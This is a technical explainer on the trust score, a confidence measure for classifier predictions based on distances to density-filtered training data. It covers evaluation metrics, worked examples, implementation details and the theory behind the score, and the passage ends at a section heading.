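# Trust scores: judging a classifier's predictions by distance to filtered training data

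## What is a trust score for?

A trust score rates a single prediction of a trained classifier. A high score suggests that the prediction is right, and a low one that it may be wrong. The score compares the input's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from training examples of the nearest other class. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and Gupta, 2018) proposed the score as an alternative to the confidence figure that most classifiers already produce.

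A program that reads handwritten digits on cheques might misread a nine with a barely closed loop as a four, with 95% confidence. Plenty of clean fours also get 95%, so the confidence doesn't distinguish this mistake from a correct reading. A trust score compares the new image with the training images. If the closest training nine is nearer to the new image than the closest four is, the score falls below one and the reading looks suspicious, however high the confidence. If the closest four is nearer, the trust score is high too, and the mistake goes undetected.

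### Confidence, neighbours and the best possible rule

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a number for every label, called a logit, and then applying the softmax function. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one. People usually call the largest output the classifier's confidence. If the logits for the badly written nine are 5 for "four", 2 for "nine" and far lower for everything else, softmax gives roughly 95% for "four" and 5% for "nine". If the logit for "four" were 6 instead, the confidence would be 98%.

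Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blamed this fast exponential growth for many confident mistakes. Their digit classifier gave an average confidence of 91% to images of random noise and 86% to digits it misclassified. But they found that wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than right ones, so confidence is still useful for sorting predictions even when the percentages are misleading. Confidence became the baseline against which later methods, including trust scores, are compared.

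Nearest-neighbour classification needs no logits. It stores the labelled training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one, or the most common label among the *k* closest. Jiang and colleagues say their score measures agreement between the classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier that has first discarded outlying training points. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked how the score's performance relates to that of the nearest-neighbour classifier inside it. The score can be useful even if the nearest-neighbour classifier is the less accurate of the two, as long as they make mistakes on different inputs.

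Both are measured against the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule that always picks the most probable label given the input. Nobody has this rule in practice, and even it would make mistakes. If 60% of the people who produce a certain scrawl mean a four and 40% mean a nine, the optimal answer is "four", which is wrong 40% of the time. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call this Bayes noise and treat it as the only irreducible source of error in their analysis.

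The theory concerns agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, not correctness. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a low score indicates a relatively high chance of misclassification, not a certainty. With two classes, that chance might be close to fifty percent.

### Three different jobs

People want at least three things from a score like this and often conflate them. Calibration means that confidence matches how often predictions are right, so 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Error detection, also known as misclassification detection or failure prediction, means ranking right predictions above wrong ones. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs unlike the training data, such as a letter Q given to a digit classifier.

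Ten readings of handwritten digits are enough to show that calibration and error detection are different. The program gets eight of them right, and the fifth row is the badly written nine.

| Rank | Confidence | Confidence minus 13 points | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 86% | right |
| 2 | 98% | 85% | right |
| 3 | 97% | 84% | right |
| 4 | 96% | 83% | right |
| 5 | 95% | 82% | **wrong** |
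| 6 | 93% | 80% | right |
| 7 | 91% | 78% | right |
| 8 | 90% | 77% | right |
| 9 | 88% | 75% | right |
| 10 | 83% | 70% | **wrong** |

Average confidence is 93% and accuracy is 80%, so the program is overconfident by 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from every row makes the two averages match, which is about the only calibration check available with ten predictions. But the order stays the same, with the misread nine still in fifth place, and any cut-off that let it through before has an equivalent, 13 points lower, that lets it through now. Giving all ten readings a confidence of 80% would also make the averages match, but it would remove the ranking. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, conclude that calibration and ranking are independent, and that anyone who just wants to set aside doubtful cases needs only the ranking.

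In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) ran the same demonstration on 10,000 simulated predictions. Two models gave identical labels, but one had accurate confidences and the other had confidences squeezed into the range from 90% to 100%. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.02 for the accurate model and 0.45 for the squeezed one, yet both models' confidences ranked their errors equally well.

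The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended it after finding that calibration got worse in modern networks even as their accuracy improved. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted label.

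With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the ranking either, but with three or more, two inputs can swap places, as Rabanser and Papernot point out. For example, one image might have probabilities of 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, and another 69%, 31% and almost 0%. At a temperature of 2, the 75% falls to about 55%, while the 69% falls only to about 60%. The effect is small in practice. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall in ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the shortfall more. They conclude that better error detection needs information that reorders predictions, and distance to the training data is one candidate.

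Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting wrong labels. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may well label a breed of ape correctly even if that breed never appeared in training, yet mistake an ordinary bear for an ape. A training choice can improve one kind of detection and worsen the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, once normally and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix version was better at spotting unfamiliar images and worse at ranking its errors on familiar ones. They propose two scores, each with its own cut-off, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether to trust the label of a familiar input.

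A good outlier detector can be useless for detecting a classifier's errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) used Deep kNN, a neighbour-distance method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, to rank one widely used image classifier's predictions on corrupted and unusual photographs. The ranking separated correct predictions from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Measuring error detection

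The table above has enough data to compute all the common metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table's eight correct readings and two wrong ones make sixteen pairs. All eight correct readings score higher than the error in last place, but only four score higher than the misread nine, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

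AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the target. To compute it, we flag predictions from the bottom of the list up. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors flagged. Flagging only the last row gives 100% precision and finds half the errors. Finding the other error, the misread nine, means flagging six rows, which lowers precision to 2/6. The average of the two precisions is 67%.

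A random order would have an AUPR-Error of about the error rate, here 20%, so the score should be read against that baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel report 48% for their digit classifier, against a baseline of 1.7%, and 62% for their CIFAR-100 classifier, against a baseline of 21%. The digit classifier has the lower AUPR-Error but the higher AUROC, 97% to 87%. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that AUPR can rise because detection improved or because the classifier got worse.

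The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, reverses the roles and treats correct predictions as the positives. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines it as the probability that a wrong prediction is accepted when the cut-off is low enough to accept 95% of the correct ones, so a lower value is better. With only eight correct readings, reaching 95% requires accepting all eight, so the cut-off has to admit the first nine rows. Those rows include one of the two errors, which makes the rate 50%.

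Risk-coverage curves are closest to how people would use a score. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. If the system accepts all ten readings, the risk is 20%. If it hands the last row to a person, coverage drops to 90% and the risk to 11%. At 50% coverage, the risk is back at 20% because one of the five remaining readings is the misread nine. The risk doesn't reach zero until coverage drops to 40%. The average risk over all ten levels of coverage is about 9.5%. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The best possible order of the same ten readings would reduce it to 3.1%, and researchers report the difference as excess AURC.

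Bernhardt and colleagues caution that these curves don't separate the quality of the ranking from the accuracy of the classifier. This is a problem when comparing methods that retrain the model, because each retrained model makes different errors. It matters much less here because a trust score doesn't change the classifier, so confidence and trust score are judged on the same mistakes.

The choice of metric matters when errors are rare. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), on music recognition, uses AUPR-Error and FPR95 as its primary metrics for that reason. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) reports a comparison in which the trust score and a rival method both reached 99.95% on the version of AUPR that treats correct predictions as the target, but scored 52% and 57% on AUPR-Error.

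If the misread nine in the fifth row of the ten readings ranked below the eight correct ones, AUROC and AUPR-Error would both be 100%, FPR95 would be zero, and the program could accept 80% of its readings without an error. Uniformly rescaling confidence can't make that change. A trust score might, provided that it doesn't also lower the ranking of correct readings.

### Intended uses

Jiang and colleagues had several uses in mind for the score. People could use it to decide how far to rely on a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. A system could use it to overrule the classifier and pass a decision to a human operator, or to order the operator's queue. A company could track scores over time to notice when the data had drifted from what the classifier learned at launch.

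These uses have different requirements. Handing cases to a person requires only a good ranking. Monitoring for drift is closer to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Showing the score to a patient or a customer raises the question of what it means. It is a ratio of distances, not a probability, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that the prediction is twice as likely to be right. The experiments in the 2018 paper tested ranking, by measuring how often the classifier was right among high-scoring predictions and wrong among low-scoring ones, so support for the other uses has to come from elsewhere.

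Jiang and colleagues also weakened their claim within the year. Their May 2018 abstract called the score "considerably more effective" than the classifier's confidence. In the NeurIPS version, which added Melody Guan as an author, they wrote "more effective in many situations".

The name "trust score" is also used for a different method. *TRUST* (2025), short for "Test-time Resource Utilization for Superior Trustworthiness", has a "TRUST score" that places an image in the main body or the tail of a dataset. Results for one method are not evidence about the other.

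There is good reason to doubt that distances will always help. The classifier learned from the same training examples, and distances that use a network's internal features start from the same numbers as its softmax. Shin and Kim found a great deal of overlap between distances and softmax confidence. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, improved a distance-based score by 5.6 points of AUROC when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. The remaining improvement was largest where confidence ranked errors poorly. The question is therefore when distances to labelled examples contain information about a classifier's errors that its own confidence lacks.

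## How is a trust score computed?

Computing a trust score requires only labelled training examples, a distance measure and the label the classifier predicted. The classifier's confidence isn't used, so two classifiers that give an input the same label also get the same score for it, provided the distances use the same features. Jiang and colleagues split the calculation into two algorithms. The first runs once, in advance, and removes training points from sparse regions. The second runs for every prediction and divides one distance by another.

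### Removing sparse points

The filter works on one class at a time. For each training point in the class, it finds the smallest ball centred on that point that contains at least *k* points of the class, including the point itself. The ball's radius is smaller where the class's points are closer together. The filter then sets a cut-off, ε, to the smallest value for which at most a fraction α of the radii are larger than ε. The points with a radius of ε or less form the filtered training set for that class.

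The radius is a stand-in for density. The nearest-neighbour estimate of a class's density at a point is

$$\frac{k}{n \cdot v_D \cdot r^D}$$

where *r* is the radius, *n* the number of points in the class, *D* the number of coordinates and *v_D* the volume of a ball of radius one. Everything except *r* is the same throughout a class, so the largest radii mark the lowest estimated densities, and the filter never has to compute the densities themselves. Its target is the high-density set, the region where the class's true density is above the level that leaves out a fraction α of its probability. How closely it gets there depends on the amount of data and the shape of the region.

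### Dividing the distances

For a new input, the second algorithm finds the distance to each class, meaning the distance to the closest point in that class's filtered set. Then

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

If the score is below 1, the filtered point closest to the input belongs to a class other than the predicted one, so a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered set would disagree with the prediction. Conversely, if that classifier disagrees, the score must be below 1. A score of exactly 1 means that the closest filtered point of the predicted class and the closest of any other class are equally far from the input.

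For a given input, only the label of the nearest class can score above 1. Its score is the distance to the second-nearest class divided by the distance to the nearest. Jiang and colleagues used this ratio, regardless of the predicted label, as one of their baselines. It measures how ambiguous an input is, but it can't show whether the classifier chose the wrong class.

### A worked example

Class A has four training points at the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and one stray point at (5,1). Class B has four training points at (6,0), (7,0), (6,1) and (7,1). The classifier predicts A for an input at (5,0).

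Without a filter, the closest A point is the stray and the closest B point is (6,0), each at a distance of 1. The score is 1/1 = 1, so a single stray training point makes the prediction look borderline.

Now let *k* = 2 and α = 0.2. Because the count includes the point itself, each radius is the distance to the nearest other member of the class. The radius is 1 for each corner of the A square and 4 for the stray. One of the five A points may exceed the cut-off, so ε is 1 and the filter removes the stray. Every radius in class B is 1, so none exceeds the cut-off and all four points stay. The closest remaining A point to the input is (1,0), at a distance of 4, and the score falls to 1/4.

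| Input | Prediction | Stray | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0) | A | kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (5,0) | A | removed | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| (2,0) | A | removed | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (2,0) | B | removed | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |

The last two rows have the same input and distances and differ only in the prediction. With two classes, switching the prediction replaces the score with its reciprocal.

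The drop to 1/4 for (5,0) is a useful warning if the stray was a B mislabelled as A. But if the stray was a rare kind of A and the new input is another of that kind, the filter has lowered the trust score of a correct prediction.

### What the filter can get wrong

Jiang and colleagues fixed *k* at 10 in their experiments. The right α depends on the data, so they chose it by cross-validation from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, trying each value on labelled examples held back from the calculation and keeping the one that did best. But a single α applies to every class, so a clean class loses about as large a share of its points as a messy one, and it loses them from its edges.

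The choice of *k* determines how small a subgroup must be for the filter to remove it. Suppose nine nearly identical examples sit far from the rest of their class. With *k* = 10, the radius around each one must reach a tenth point outside the group, so all nine get large radii, just as isolated points would. Ten nearly identical examples would all get tiny radii and be kept, even if all ten had the wrong label, because the density filter doesn't take the other classes into account.

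Very small classes are also a problem for the density filter. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) used two photograph collections in which some classes have only five images in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. No ball can contain ten images from a class of five, so a filter with *k* = 10 can't be applied to those classes. They skipped the filter on all their datasets, but the reason they gave was computing time.

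An older alternative is to remove points whose neighbours have other labels. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, deleted every training point whose label disagreed with the majority of its *K* nearest neighbours, then classified new inputs by the single nearest remaining point. For *K* = 3 and two bell-shaped classes that overlapped slightly, he calculated that the error rate with unlimited data would be only about 10% higher, in relative terms, than that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. In the worked example, Wilson's rule deletes the stray, whose three nearest neighbours are all Bs, and keeps the other eight points.

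The label filter in Alibi, an open-source library from Seldon, differs from Wilson's rule, although their descriptions sound alike. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.trustscore*, the filter finds the most common label around each point and removes the points where that label has the smallest share. It doesn't check whether the most common label is the point's own. In the worked example, with four neighbours counting the point itself, three of the four are Bs around both the stray A at (5,1) and the correctly labelled B at (6,1), so the filter removes both or neither. A mislabelled point deep inside another class is even less likely to be removed, because almost all its neighbours share a label. The filter therefore mostly removes points near the border between classes rather than mislabelled points.

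### Features and distances

Nearest-neighbour methods are sensitive to units. Suppose a bank's classifier predicts "repays" for a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. The closest "repays" example is 31 and earns $50,500, and the closest "defaults" example is 60 and earns $50,100. With income in dollars, the distances are about 500 and 104, so the trust score is 0.2. With income in thousands of dollars, they are about 1.1 and 30, and the score is 27.

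The Alibi library's guide to the method, *Trust Scores*, warns about features with very different scales. The traditional remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, as *Catalog-based detection of unrecognized blends in deep optical ground based imaging* (2025) describes in an astronomical setting. This gives every feature similar weight, including irrelevant ones. With neural networks, a larger choice is which layer's activations to use as features.

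Random forests avoid the problem of units because rescaling a feature doesn't affect how they measure closeness. Their measure, called proximity, is based on how often the trees sort two examples into the same leaf. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) builds a similar ratio from proximities, with the proposed class in the numerator because a higher proximity means that two points are closer.

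Euclidean distance is the usual choice elsewhere, and there is little evidence that another would be generally better. *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation* (Chouragui, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the sum of the coordinate differences and the largest single difference, on five image datasets with three models each. None of the three was best overall. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest-difference measure had a calibration error of 3.0%, against 1.2% for the other two, but for boosted trees on traffic signs it was the best of the three. These figures measure calibration rather than ranking.

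Chouragui and colleagues also depart from the trust score in a more basic way, by taking half the difference between the two distances instead of their ratio. A score of 0 then means that the distances are equal, as a trust score of 1 does. The score is also a distance that the input can move in any direction without changing which side is nearer. For the input (2,0) with prediction A, it is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and moving the input 1.5 to the right puts it halfway between the closest A and the closest B.

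The ratio and the difference flag the same predictions as suspicious, but they rank the rest differently. An input at distance 1 from the predicted class and 2 from the nearest other class has a ratio of 2 and a half-difference of 0.5. An input at distances 10 and 12 has a ratio of 1.2 and a half-difference of 1. The first input therefore ranks higher by ratio but lower by difference. An input far from everything gets a ratio close to 1, however large the absolute gap between its two distances.

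### What the software does

Google (2018) released Python code for trust scores, and Alibi extends it. Neither filters the training data by default, so their default settings omit a step of the paper's method.

Both also measure the distance to the second-nearest point of each class by default, where the paper uses the nearest. No comment in the code explains why. This default prevents a training point scored against its own class from being matched to itself at distance zero. It also gives some protection against strays, even without a filter. In the worked example, the second-nearest A to (5,0) is 4 away and the second-nearest B about 1.41, so the unfiltered score is 0.35, and removing the stray only changes it to 0.34. However, with two classes, a score below 1 now means that the classifier disagrees with the majority of the three nearest neighbours, rather than with the single nearest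 one.

Alibi's users can choose a different neighbour or average the distances to the first *k*. Averaging should be steadier, and there is some evidence for it from a related method. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares an input's distances to examples the classifier got right with its distances to examples it got wrong. Averaging the logarithms of *k* distances worked better there than using the *k*-th distance alone.

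Smaller differences between the implementations could also make results hard to reproduce. Google's density filter counts the point itself among the *k* nearest, as the paper does, but Alibi's doesn't, so with *k* = 10 Google's uses the distance to the ninth other point and Alibi's uses the distance to the tenth. Google's label filter also appears to have a bug. It computes its cut-off from every class's share at every point, instead of from each point's largest share. With two classes, half of those shares are 0.5 or less and every point's largest share is at least 0.5, so the filter removes nothing for any α up to 1/2. Alibi's version corrects this.

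### Memory and search time

Nearest-neighbour methods keep their training examples instead of building a model from them, as scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* explains, so they need memory as well as search time. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017), which proposed an earlier neighbour-based score, found the extra storage insignificant next to the size of its networks, but that doesn't hold for larger datasets. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, and the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 activations. At four bytes per number, storing these activations for every photograph takes about 10.5 gigabytes, around a hundred times as much as the network itself.

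The simplest search compares the input with every stored example. For ImageNet, this takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per prediction, somewhat fewer than ResNet-50 needs to make the prediction. This is practical on a graphics processor, and Kaur and colleagues used this kind of exhaustive search.

Google's code and Alibi use k-d trees instead. A k-d tree splits the points into nested boxes, one coordinate at a time, so that a search can rule out whole boxes without checking each point inside. *Benchmarking Nearest Neighbor Searches in Python* (2013) reports that finding neighbours for all *N* points typically takes time proportional to *N*² by exhaustive search and *N* log *N* with trees. The saving shrinks as the number of coordinates grows, because fewer boxes are far enough away to rule out. Both programs also build a separate tree for each class and search all of them for every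 prediction, so each prediction takes as many searches as there are classes.

Trust scores are even harder to compute when a classifier labels every pixel of an image, because each training pixel is a potential neighbour and a single picture of 360 by 480 pixels contributes 172,800 of them. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* reports a test on road scenes that used a heavily reduced version of the trust score. The researchers could compute scores only for a small random sample of pixels, which they compared with a small random sample of training pixels.

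Jiang and colleagues suggest approximate search as one way to save time. An approximate search returns a point that is close but perhaps not the closest, so it can overestimate a distance but never underestimate it. Overestimating the numerator makes the score too high, and overestimating the denominator makes it too low. If neither distance is more than 10% too long, a true score of 1.5 comes out between about 1.36 and 1.65. Errors of that size matter only for predictions near a cut-off, but many fast methods don't guarantee such a limit and occasionally miss the nearest point by a wide margin.

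In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues used a different shortcut for handwritten digits and ImageNet, reducing the data to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Dropping the other directions can only shorten a distance, but it may shorten one of the two distances in the trust score more than the other, so their ratio can rise or fall.

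### Earlier uses of the ratio

The ratio of distances was at least 17 years old when Jiang and colleagues published. *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2002) defined the "strangeness" of an example with a given label as the sum of its *k* smallest distances to examples with that label, divided by the sum of its *k* smallest distances to examples with other labels. They normally used *k* = 1, which makes strangeness exactly the inverse of an unfiltered trust score. Software documentation from Royal Holloway, their college, traces the method to a technical report of June 2001. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) credits the ratio to Shafer and Vovk, who included it in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), but the 2002 paper already had the formula.

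Proedrou and colleagues used the ratio in conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn such "nonconformity" measures into statements with a guaranteed error rate. They tried each possible label on the new example and calculated the share of all examples, including the new one, that were at least as strange. In the worked example, with the stray left in, the input (2,0) has a strangeness of 1/4 as an A, and six of the ten examples are at least that strange. As a B, its strangeness is 4, and only the input itself and the stray are at least that strange, so the share is two in ten. The method predicts A with a confidence of 80%, which is one minus the share for the runner-up.

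These shares have a statistical guarantee that a bare ratio of distances lacks, if the examples are independent draws from the same source.

*problexity* (2022), a library for measuring how hard a classification problem is, uses the same comparison of distances to describe a whole dataset. It compares each example's distance to its nearest neighbour of the same class with its distance to its nearest neighbour of another class, then combines the results into one number.

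Jiang and colleagues cited no work on conformal prediction in the first version of their paper. They extended the older ratio with a density filter and a theory connecting the result to the Bayes-optimal classifier. They also used the ratio to judge labels from a separate classifier, whereas Proedrou and colleagues used it both to choose the label and to judge it.

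## What do the theorems guarantee?

Jiang and colleagues prove four theorems. The first three bound how far the points kept by the filter can be from the high-density set it is meant to find, but these bounds are informative only with a great deal of data. The fourth gives conditions under which a high trust score means that the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a low score means that it disagrees. These conditions include a strong assumption about the classes.

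### What the filter is meant to find

Suppose a blood marker is normally distributed in healthy people, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With α = 0.05, the high-density set of the healthy class runs from −1.96 to 1.96. It contains 95% of healthy people, and every value inside it is more common than any value outside. In the theorems, λ_α is the density at the edge of this set.

The filter returns a collection of training points, while the high-density set is a region. The theorems compare the two using the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either set is from the other set. If the filter keeps a stray healthy person at 2.5, that point is 0.54 outside the region. If neighbouring kept points inside the region are at most 0.3 apart, every part of the region between them is within 0.15 of one. The Hausdorff distance is then 0.54 because of the single stray. This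 strict measure is useful here because replacing the true region with the filtered points changes any input's distance to the class by at most the Hausdorff distance.

The theorems also need the density to behave well near the edge of the region. The gap between the density and λ_α must grow in proportion to the distance from the edge raised to some power β, within constant factors. With β = 1 the density slopes steadily through the edge, as the bell curve does. With β = 2 it is nearly flat there, and a small error in the level moves the edge a long way. The region also can't become arbitrarily thin. (As printed, the first condition uses distance to the region instead of distance to its edge. That distance is zero everywhere inside, which would force the density to be constant just inside the edge. The proof needs distance to the edge.)

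### How much data the filter needs

Theorem 1 covers data that fill all *D* coordinates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Hausdorff distance is at most

$$C\left(n^{-1/(2D)} + (\log n)^{1/(2\beta)}\,k^{-1/(2\beta)}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of training points in the class, *k* is the number of neighbours the filter uses and *C* is a constant that depends on the density and on δ. The theorem allows *k* to range from a multiple of log *n* up to roughly *n* to the power 2β/(2β+*D*). At the top of that range the second term becomes *n* to the power −1/(2β+*D*), ignoring logarithms.

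The first term arises because λ_α is unknown and the filter has to estimate it by counting points. The share of *n* random points that lands in a region typically differs from the region's true probability by about 1/√*n*. The filter therefore uses a slightly wrong α, and the first term bounds how far this can move the edge. The second term is the error that would remain even with the correct level.

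The table gives both terms for 10,000 training points and β = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The dimension in the last row is the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image.

| Coordinates (*D*) | First term | Data needed to halve it | Second term | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 16 times as much | 0.10 | 16 times as much |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1.1 trillion times | 0.66 | 4.2 million times |
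| 784 | 0.99 | about 10⁴⁷² times | 0.99 | about 4 × 10²³⁶ times |

Both terms equal 1 for a single training point, so a value of 0.99 with ten thousand points means the bound has fallen by only about 1%.

The first term is larger than it needs to be. To bound how far the edge can move, the proof uses a lower bound on the volume of a thin shell around the region, proportional to *r* to the power *D* for a shell of thickness *r*. But the volume of a shell around a solid region is roughly proportional to *r* itself. Using that in the same proof would shrink the first term to about 1/√*n*, well below the second term in every row of the table.

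Later theory supports this. *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets* (Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves, 2019) studies a different estimator of regions that contain a fixed share of the probability. Its rate has no term like the first one in the table. For a density with one continuous derivative near the edge and a clear slope there, the rate matches the table's second term, up to logarithmic factors. So having to find the level slows the rate very little, and at *D* = 20, halving the error takes a few million times as much data instead of a trillion times as much.

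Their estimator, though, has the advantage of filling in the space between sample points to make a solid region, while the trust score's filter only keeps points. With *n* points in *D* dimensions, the gaps between them shrink no faster than *n* to the power −1/*D*, a limit that a better proof can't remove. Halving the gaps takes 2 to the power *D* times as much data, which is 4 times at *D* = 2 and about a million times at *D* = 20.

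*Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets*, by Cadre, derived an exact convergence rate for regions of fixed probability, whose density level is unknown, more than a decade before Jiang and colleagues' analysis. So Jiang and colleagues aren't quite right to present the unknown level as new on the grounds that earlier work assumed it was known. However, Cadre measured error by the volume of the mismatch between the estimated and true regions, and a long thin spike can add a lot to the Hausdorff distance while having almost no volume.

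### Data on a curved surface

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and the digits people write differ in far fewer than 784 independent ways, such as slant and thickness. If they varied in all 784, the last row of the table would leave no hope of a useful guarantee. Theorem 2 covers data that lie exactly on a smooth *d*-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the *D*-dimensional space, such as the surface of a balloon (*d* = 2, *D* = 3). The surface must have limited curvature and no edges, and the density must stay above some positive minimum everywhere on it. The bound is then the same as in Theorem 1, with the intrinsic dimension *d* in place of the ambient dimension *D*.

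The substitution works because a small ball centred on the balloon's surface contains a nearly flat disc of rubber. Doubling the ball's radius therefore gives about four times as many neighbours, rather than the eight times as many it would give if points filled the room. The filter doesn't require a value for *d* because it only ranks points by radius. For data with *d* = 2, the first term is 0.10 even if each example has 784 pixels.

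The printed rate is too optimistic for some densities. It comes from an earlier paper by the lead author, *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN* (Jiang, 2017), where the largest permitted *k* depends on the smaller of 1 and β. The trust-score paper prints the larger of the two, although the proof in its appendix requires the smaller. This makes no difference at β = 1. At β = 2 and *d* = 10, the printed formulas give an overall rate of *n* to the power −1/20, and the corrected formulas give *n* to the power −1/24. Jiang left open whether the manifold rate is the best possible when β is above 1.

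The strength of Theorem 2's guarantee depends on *d*, and estimates of *d* for images vary widely. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from the spacing of nearest neighbours, since the number of points within a distance *r* should grow like *r* to the power *d*. Depending on how many neighbours they used, they got 7 to 13 for MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. To check the method, they generated artificial images with at most ten free variables, and the estimates were close to ten.

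Methods based on diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise, give much higher estimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports about 97 for MNIST, and 30 when the images are shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and reports that later work found that the neighbour-based method severely underestimates the dimension. Halving the gaps between training digits would take 128 times as many images if *d* is 7, about 8,000 times if it is 13, and more than 10²⁹ times if it is 97. If *d* is 97, Theorem 2 is therefore little more reassuring than Theorem 1.

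There is better evidence that *d* matters more than *D*, at least for neural networks. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in artificial images. The networks needed more examples to reach a given accuracy when the images had more free variables, but enlarging the images without adding free variables made almost no difference.

### Two kinds of noise

Real data rarely lie exactly on a manifold, so Theorem 3 adds noise. A fraction η of the training points come from a distribution spread through the whole *D*-dimensional space, and the rest lie exactly on the manifold. If α is larger than η, the error bound is the same as in Theorem 2, but the filter finds a slightly different high-density set because some of the points it removes are noise. With 10% noise and α = 0.2, it removes 20 of every 100 points, and about ten of those are noise. The other ten come from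 the 90 points on the manifold, so the filter finds the manifold's high-density set for α = 10/90, or about 0.11.

The filter can separate noise from genuine data because noise spread through more dimensions is thinner at small scales. In a ball of radius *r* centred on the manifold, the ratio of noise to genuine data is at most proportional to *r* to the power *D* − *d*, where *D* is the dimension of the space and *d* is the dimension of the manifold. Halving the radius halves this limit for a two-dimensional surface in ordinary space, and divides it by 262,144 for one in 20 dimensions. As the data grow, the radii shrink, and the neighbourhoods of noise points become emptier compared with those of points on the manifold.

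This argument doesn't apply to wrong labels. If 5% of the images labelled "four" are really nines, those images lie on the surface where nines lie, rather than being spread thinly through pixel space. Balls centred on them fill up with other mislabelled nines just as fast as balls centred on fours fill up with fours. The filter may still remove them if they are sparse enough compared with the fours, but Theorem 3 doesn't prove that it will.

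Theorem 3 also does not cover small disturbances to every point, such as camera grain in photographs. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2012), in *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss*, call the type of noise in Theorem 3 "clutter" and show that it is relatively harmless. With clutter, the best possible estimator locates the manifold to within about *n* to the power −2/*d*, up to logarithms, if the share of genuine points stays fixed. But if every point has Gaussian noise of a fixed size, no estimator can achieve an error smaller than a constant divided by log *n*. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of points, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, and halving it again requires 10¹⁶ points.

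*Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (2022) calls this rate "extremely slow" and notes that theorists commonly avoid it by assuming that the noise shrinks as the sample grows. That assumption doesn't fit camera grain, which stays the same however many photographs are taken. Jiang and colleagues motivate Theorem 3 with data that lie near a manifold, which describes grainy photographs well, but the theorem assumes that most of the data lie exactly on it. The lower bound means that Theorem 3 can't be extended to such photographs, but it doesn't show that trust scores fail on them, since a useful ranking may not require locating the manifold precisely.

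### From distances to labels

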